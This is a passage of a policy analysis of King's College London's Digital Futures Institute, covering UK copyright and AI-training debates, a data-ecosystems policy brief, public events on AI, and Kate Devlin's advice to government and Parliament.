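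The Centre now also works on who could run such schemes. In October 2025 it launched a Data Empowerment Clinic, funded by the McGovern Foundation, which supports grassroots groups and involves students. King's College London also lists a symposium on the National Data Library, the government's planned service for access to public data, among events linked to Delacroix. The symposium took place on 9 June, probably in 2025, but the listing does not describe the Centre's role.

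### The dispute over copyright and AI training

In late 2024 the government consulted on how copyright should apply to AI. It preferred a text and data mining exception that would have let developers copy works to train their models without permission, unless the owners had opted out. Most of the creative industries strongly opposed this, according to *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), an article from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Parliament then required the government, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to report on its progress.

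Creators object that companies use their work without consent or payment to build products that may compete with them. An opt-out also puts most of the burden on them. An illustrator can mark her website as closed to AI training, but her pictures may appear on a client's site, in a magazine's archive and on social media. She would have to find each copy, work out how to opt out there and check that developers had complied.

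Developers argue that training needs far more text and images than anyone could license one by one, and that the owners of much of it are impossible to trace. They also say that a model learns general patterns from works and seldom reproduces them. In their view, strict rules would move training to countries with looser ones. EU copyright law already allows commercial text and data mining unless rights holders opt out.

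UK copyright law generally covers copying in the UK, so a developer who moves training abroad may not need a UK licence. This limits what the UK can achieve alone, but it doesn't show that creators should go unpaid. Licensing could also favour the largest AI companies, which can best afford to pay.

### The Centre's policy brief

The Centre for Data Futures and King's Information and Intellectual Property Hub held a workshop on these questions on 22 October 2025. The resulting policy brief, *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI* (Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix, 2026), argues that copyright reform is necessary but can't deal with all the effects of AI on creative work. Tanya Aplin is a professor of intellectual property law at King's, and Marta Arisi is a researcher at Sciences Po Law School in Paris.

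Aplin and colleagues compare data to water. Many countries once treated water mainly as the property of landowners and later moved to permits, because one person's use affects everyone downstream. Similarly, a licence might satisfy a publisher and an AI company but still harm people outside the deal, such as freelancers who lose commissions to the resulting model.

One of the brief's four recommendations is that the government should look beyond direct economic effects when it assesses a policy, and also consider cultural diversity, whether people can still make a living from creative work, and the "digital commons", meaning material that people share freely online. For illustrators, this could mean considering whether beginners still get the small jobs through which they learn, as well as counting lost licence fees. The brief doesn't explain how to measure such effects or weigh them against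 cheaper services and new products, and ministers would need to know both before they could use the results.

Aplin and colleagues also want transparency at every stage of AI development and use. Developers would disclose what they trained on, and the government would consider making them label AI-generated output. Disclosure would help creators find out whether a company had used their work. Labels could help developers filter AI-generated material out of their training data, where it can make models worse. The brief calls for international coordination so that companies can't avoid the rules by moving abroad.

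The most substantial recommendation is to help creators negotiate together. The government could support bargaining bodies for particular sectors, pilot data trusts or cooperatives, and clarify the law on collective negotiation, because competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on a price as a cartel. The brief also recommends finding ways to include creators whom no organisation represents. An illustrators' body could, for example, offer developers one licence for all its members' work, divide the fees and refuse companies that won't disclose their training data.

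This is the same idea as the data trust, and it would probably work better here than for medical records. Owners can already transfer or license copyright, so no legislature would first have to make the rights transferable, and collecting societies have long managed music rights for their members. But collective bargaining gives creators power only if they have something to withhold. Developers could ignore the illustrators' body under a copyright exception with no opt-out, whereas an opt-out would let it withdraw all its members' work at once and then negotiate. The brief's main proposal for going beyond copyright therefore depends heavily on how copyright law changes.

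Finally, Aplin and colleagues want the UK to lead on "socially sustainable AI governance" instead of competing with other countries to offer the broadest copyright exception. This is more a general direction than a specific measure. A developer choosing where to train a model would probably still care more about legal risk and the price of electricity.

### What the Lords and the government said

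The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on AI and copyright on 6 March 2026 and came down firmly on the side of licensing. The government laid its own report and an impact assessment before Parliament on 18 March. It later replied to the committee that it no longer had a preferred option. SCL summarises the two positions, as they stood in May 2026:

| Issue | Lords committee | Government |
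|---|---|---|
| Licences | Commercial developers must obtain licences for copyrighted training material | Current law already requires licences; no commitment to new legislation |
| Text and data mining exception | Rule it out for commercial AI, and settle policy within 12 months | No preferred option; will watch developments abroad |
| Transparency | Large developers should tell regulators what data they acquired and how they used it | Sympathetic, but concerned about costs for small companies and training moving overseas |
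| Negotiation | Help creators track and license their work, possibly through collective management | Will support a pilot marketplace but not intervene directly in licensing |
| AI imitations of a person's face or voice | Give people clearer rights | Agrees that the law is outdated; plans a consultation |

The government's statement that developers already need licences helps creators less than it seems to. As the committee pointed out, an illustrator can't easily enforce her rights against a company if she can't find out whether it copied her work. For many creators, the decision on transparency may therefore matter as much as the decision on the exception.

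No official document is known to cite the Centre's brief. King's College London announced it on 2 March, four days before the Lords report and sixteen before the government's, which was too late to influence either much. Its ideas may have reached officials earlier, because policymakers attended the October workshop and the authors were in contact with others before the March report. The government has set up a taskforce on AI labelling and promised a working group for smaller creative organisations, both in line with the brief's aims. But the Lords committee also wanted more support for smaller organisations, and the government had received many other submissions on these questions.

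The government has so far offered much less on collective bargaining than the brief asks for. Its planned Creative Content Exchange is an online marketplace where owners can license digitised cultural and creative works. The exchange could help an illustrator find a buyer, but if she has to negotiate alone, a developer can still go to someone else who will accept less.

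## How the work reaches government and the public

The copyright brief was written for policymakers, but most of the Institute's work reaches people in other ways, mainly through public events, advice to officials and evidence to Parliament. This work can win attention, access or influence. For example, a civil servant might attend a talk about therapy chatbots, later ask the speaker to comment on a draft rule, and then change the draft because of his comments. Attention is easy to document because organisers announce events and publish videos, but influence is hard to show because officials hear from many people and rarely say who changed their minds.

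### The January 2024 panel

On 16 January 2024, the Digital Futures Institute and the Policy Institute held a discussion at Science Gallery London about where AI development and regulation should go next. The outside speakers included Jennifer Beroshi, a head of policy at Google DeepMind, and Michelle Clement, researcher-in-residence at 10 Downing Street, according to King's College London's *King's academics and industry experts discuss developing AI* (2024).

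Joanna Zylinska, from the Department of Digital Humanities, said people should "move beyond the panic" about AI. She pointed out that many nineteenth-century intellectuals thought photography would kill painting, but painting changed and carried on. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear that AI will end art. It helps less with regulation, because a government also has to consider the portrait painters, who could lose their customers even if painting survived.

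James Snook, a director at the advisory firm Flint Global, said policymakers have to decide when to intervene and how far, given "the amount of harm we are willing to tolerate". For example, a government could make developers prove that a hiring tool is fair before they sell it, or let them sell it and punish discrimination afterwards. Testing before sale would prevent more harm, but it would delay useful products and burden small companies most. Snook's description fits this choice well but leaves open who should decide how much harm is tolerable.

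The panel brought the Institute an audience and some contact with people close to policy. But judging by her title, Clement's job was research rather than policymaking, and there is no sign that the government or Google DeepMind did anything differently afterwards.

### Stephen Fry on regulating AI like money

The actor and writer Stephen Fry opened the Institute's Living Well with Technology series on 12 September 2024. He argued that companies care more about what AI can do than about its safety. He also said leaders would act only under pressure from every part of society, including universities, judges, unions and pensioners (King's College London, *AI development should not be left to tech companies*, 2024).

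Fry accepted that AI systems can go wrong on their own, through bias or invented facts. But in the published text, quoted in TidBITS' *AI: A Means to an End or a Means to Our End?* (2024), he saw a greater danger in what countries, corporations and criminals would do with them out of greed. He took up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that governments should treat AI like money, rather than like cars or nuclear weapons. Roar News' *He's A National Treasure* adds that he wanted the rules to be as strict and "multilateral" as those for money.

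Governments license and inspect banks, punish counterfeiters and, because money crosses borders, agree international standards. A similar approach to AI could mean licensing the largest developers and banning people from passing a machine off as a person.

It works less well for AI models that anyone can download, because a regulator can usually find a bank but can't find everyone who runs a copy of such a model. Fry's remedy is also harder to achieve because countries would have to write and enforce the rules, and he expects them to be among those who misuse AI. That may be why he relied so much on public pressure, though voters may also want their own country to get ahead.

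Marcus Weldon, a former president of Bell Labs who chairs the Institute's Advisory Council, joined Fry on stage. He later developed Dennett's point about counterfeiting into more detailed proposals. Weldon, in *Reflections*, sets out five transparency rules, each of which raises a difficulty:

| Rule | What it would require of an AI system | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Disclose that it is an AI when a person asks | People who are fooled may not think to ask |
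| Validity | Disclose its goals, the origin of its training data and its accuracy on known tests | A system can pass known tests and still fail in ordinary use |
| Influence | Disclose when it selects or moderates what people see, and on what principle | A general principle doesn't tell a user why she saw a particular post |
| Benevolence | Guarantee not to use people's data to their material detriment | Even a fair refusal of a loan is to the applicant's detriment |
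| Explanation | Give its main reasons in words that people understand | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |

Weldon also predicts that the workings of these systems will be "inherently impenetrable" to people. If so, nobody could check whether an explanation was true, and the last rule would be of little use.

The identification rule would be the easiest to enforce. The EU had already adopted a stronger version in its AI Act, which requires developers to make sure people are told they are dealing with an AI without having to ask, unless it is obvious. If the UK did the same, it would be hard to trace the decision to a lecture at King's.

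Readers of TidBITS, a newsletter for Apple users, discussed Fry's lecture at length, and one had sent the text to colleagues and friends. There is no evidence that the lecture changed what any government or company did.

### Later events

Devlin relaunched the series in May 2025 with events on the "digital futures" of literature, security, health and other subjects. She wanted the discussions to inspire action as well as inform people, according to King's College London's *Living Well With Technology series returns with new events* (2025).

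The June 2025 event on diversity produced proposals for employers and other institutions. Birgit Neu, an inclusion adviser, said organisations were cutting diversity staff while expanding their work on AI, and that reducing bias in a system is not the same as actively including people. Lewis Iwu, who runs the consultancy Purpose Union, was worried about unequal access to the best chatbots. He works with a charity that plans to give disadvantaged young people free access to premium ChatGPT.

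Iwu wanted companies, government and non-profits to take the discussion to the public and act on what people tell them. Neu put more weight on individuals learning how AI affects their own work. King's College London's *'As DEI is coming down, AI is going up'* (2025) reports no call for a specific law, so a better test of the event's effect than new legislation would be to ask employers in the audience, some months later, whether their AI and diversity teams had started working together.

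The Institute's Festival of Storytelling offered 23 free events on 2-4 June 2026, including writing workshops, talks and performances. At a panel on journalism, Martin Moore, who directs a King's centre on media and power, said access to news was becoming more unequal because some people have AI agents searching the world's news for them while others don't have a local paper. The broadcaster Samira Ahmed argued that organisations such as the BBC should respond to machine-made content by checking facts rigorously and building trust. The discussion ended with calls for stronger leadership and for regulation to protect journalism, according to King's College London's *'An uneven future'* (2026).

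The speakers don't seem to have said what the regulation should require, and the problems they described need different remedies. Labels on AI-generated articles would help readers find human reporting, which would suit a broadcaster people already trust. Labels wouldn't help a town that has no reporters, which would need someone to pay for local news, perhaps through a public fund.

The published evidence of the festival's effect is a few anonymous comments, all favourable, in King's College London's *Festival of Storytelling explores creativity, connection and the future* (2026). One person "felt my brain grow" during a talk on game narratives. The comments show that some people enjoyed the festival, but not whether it changed what anyone did or thought about AI.

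An Institute event in November 2026 addressed what King's College London's *Digital Futures of Mental Health* calls the "promises and perils" of AI in mental health. One question for regulators is whether a chatbot sold only as a companion should meet medical device standards if people use it as a therapist. It is too early to expect the event to have influenced the answer.

### Advice to the government

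In 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, appointed Devlin to its College of Experts, a pool of outside specialists who advise officials on request. She is one of 71 members chosen from nearly 1,200 applicants, according to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts* (2026).

Members give up to five days a year and receive only their expenses. In its recruitment advert, DSIT said it might ask them to comment on projects, test the projects' assumptions and financial models, identify risks early or train staff. Most of the work consists of online meetings or reviewing papers. Members usually serve for up to about 18 months, though DSIT can extend this.

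If every member gave all five days, DSIT would get 355 days of advice a year, about as much as one or two full-time staff could provide, to spread over sixteen policy areas, from AI to space. Even so, a short conversation can matter if it comes at the right time. A team designing an AI helpline might ask Devlin about people who avoid AI, and an hour with her could persuade them to keep a phone number that a person answers. But officials decide when to ask, and they may ask only after making the main decisions.

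The appointment gives Devlin access to officials, and she earned it largely as an individual. DSIT assessed applicants on their CVs and a statement of up to 500 words. It sought expertise in subjects including public engagement and how technology and society affect each other, which fits her work well. She does not advise on the Institute's behalf, though it may benefit from what she learns.

It will also be difficult to find out what the advice achieved. *College of Experts*, DSIT's privacy notice for applicants, allows DSIT to publish a member's name, job title and main affiliation, but only if the member agrees. It does not mention publishing advice. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport has a similar college of 58 experts and publishes their names and conflicts of interest.

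An expert may speak more frankly about a bad plan if her comments won't embarrass the officials responsible, which is a good reason to keep some advice private. DSIT could still publish members' interests and the subjects on which it consulted them, so that outsiders could see where an adviser might have had influence without learning what she said.

### Evidence to Parliament

Devlin gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI on 2 December 2024, a month before she took charge of the Institute. Such groups are made up of MPs and peers. Unlike select committees, they have no official status in Parliament, and the government has no duty to respond to them.

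Devlin told the group that technology companies were training models on creative work without permission. She warned that if AI took over routine creative tasks, junior staff would lose the work they learn from. She said English makes up about 60-70% of training text, which could erode less common languages and traditions. She recommended stronger copyright law, more British leadership on human rights in AI, and more attention to religious and civil society groups.

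APPG AI's *AI and Our Spiritual and Cultural Lives* (2024) includes a similar warning about languages and traditions, but its findings don't mention copyright. Later that month the government proposed the copyright exception with an opt-out, contrary to Devlin's advice. Officials had probably settled the proposal before she spoke. The government no longer favours the exception, but so many others objected to it that little of this change can be credited to her evidence.

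Devlin gave evidence as an expert on AI, again not on the Institute's behalf, and described her role in RAi UK. She also appeared as a member of the AI Faith & Civil Society Commission, where she represents Humanists UK, and said that her humanist views were personal.

RAi UK's evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of MPs and peers, is even less closely connected to the Institute. RAi UK's witness at the committee's hearing on 29 October 2025 was Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at the University of Southampton. She said that regulators in different sectors lacked the skills to regulate AI and would need training, according to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

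The month before, RAi UK and another Southampton-led project had sent the committee written evidence titled *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In it, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues recommend caution in using AI to estimate the age of young asylum seekers, because trauma can make children look older. They also want the government to explain how it will respect people's consent when it opens existing public data to AI researchers. Seven of the eight authors were at Southampton, and the other, Isabela Parisio, was a researcher at King's. The submission doesn't mention the Institute.

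The Institute is connected to this evidence through Devlin's role in RAi UK. But if the committee persuaded ministers to train regulators, the credit due to RAi UK would belong mainly to Kiden and her colleagues in Southampton.

Devlin played a more direct part in the copyright consultation by co-writing RAi UK's response. A consultation response is a formal way to put a case to officials, but anyone can send one. The Institute is not known to have made a submission to Parliament or a government consultation in its own name.

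### Devlin's other roles

Since 2019, Devlin has also been a non-executive director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and other digital rights, according to her CV (Devlin, 2026). King's College London's *Kate Devlin* links her to the university's Centre for Data Futures and the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

These roles bring knowledge that a university post may not. Campaigners hear from people harmed by automated decisions, and they know which legal rights are hard to use. Outside bodies can also introduce academics to politicians. The AI Faith & Civil Society Commission partnered in the December 2024 meeting, and two of the five people who gave evidence were its commissioners.

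Devlin's roles can also make it unclear whose position she is presenting. The Open Rights Group campaigned against the looser rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. When Devlin calls for a right to opt out of AI, a minister might reasonably wonder whether this is a research finding, the Institute's policy or a campaigner's view. The board seat doesn't make the 2026 survey less reliable, because the survey's results depend on its questions and sample. The seat matters more for her recommendations, which also depend on how she weighs privacy against cost and convenience.

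She can deal with this without giving up the board seat. At the 2024 meeting she stated several of her roles before making her case, and she could do the same when she advises DSIT. The Institute could help by saying in its publications whether a recommendation is its own or the author's.
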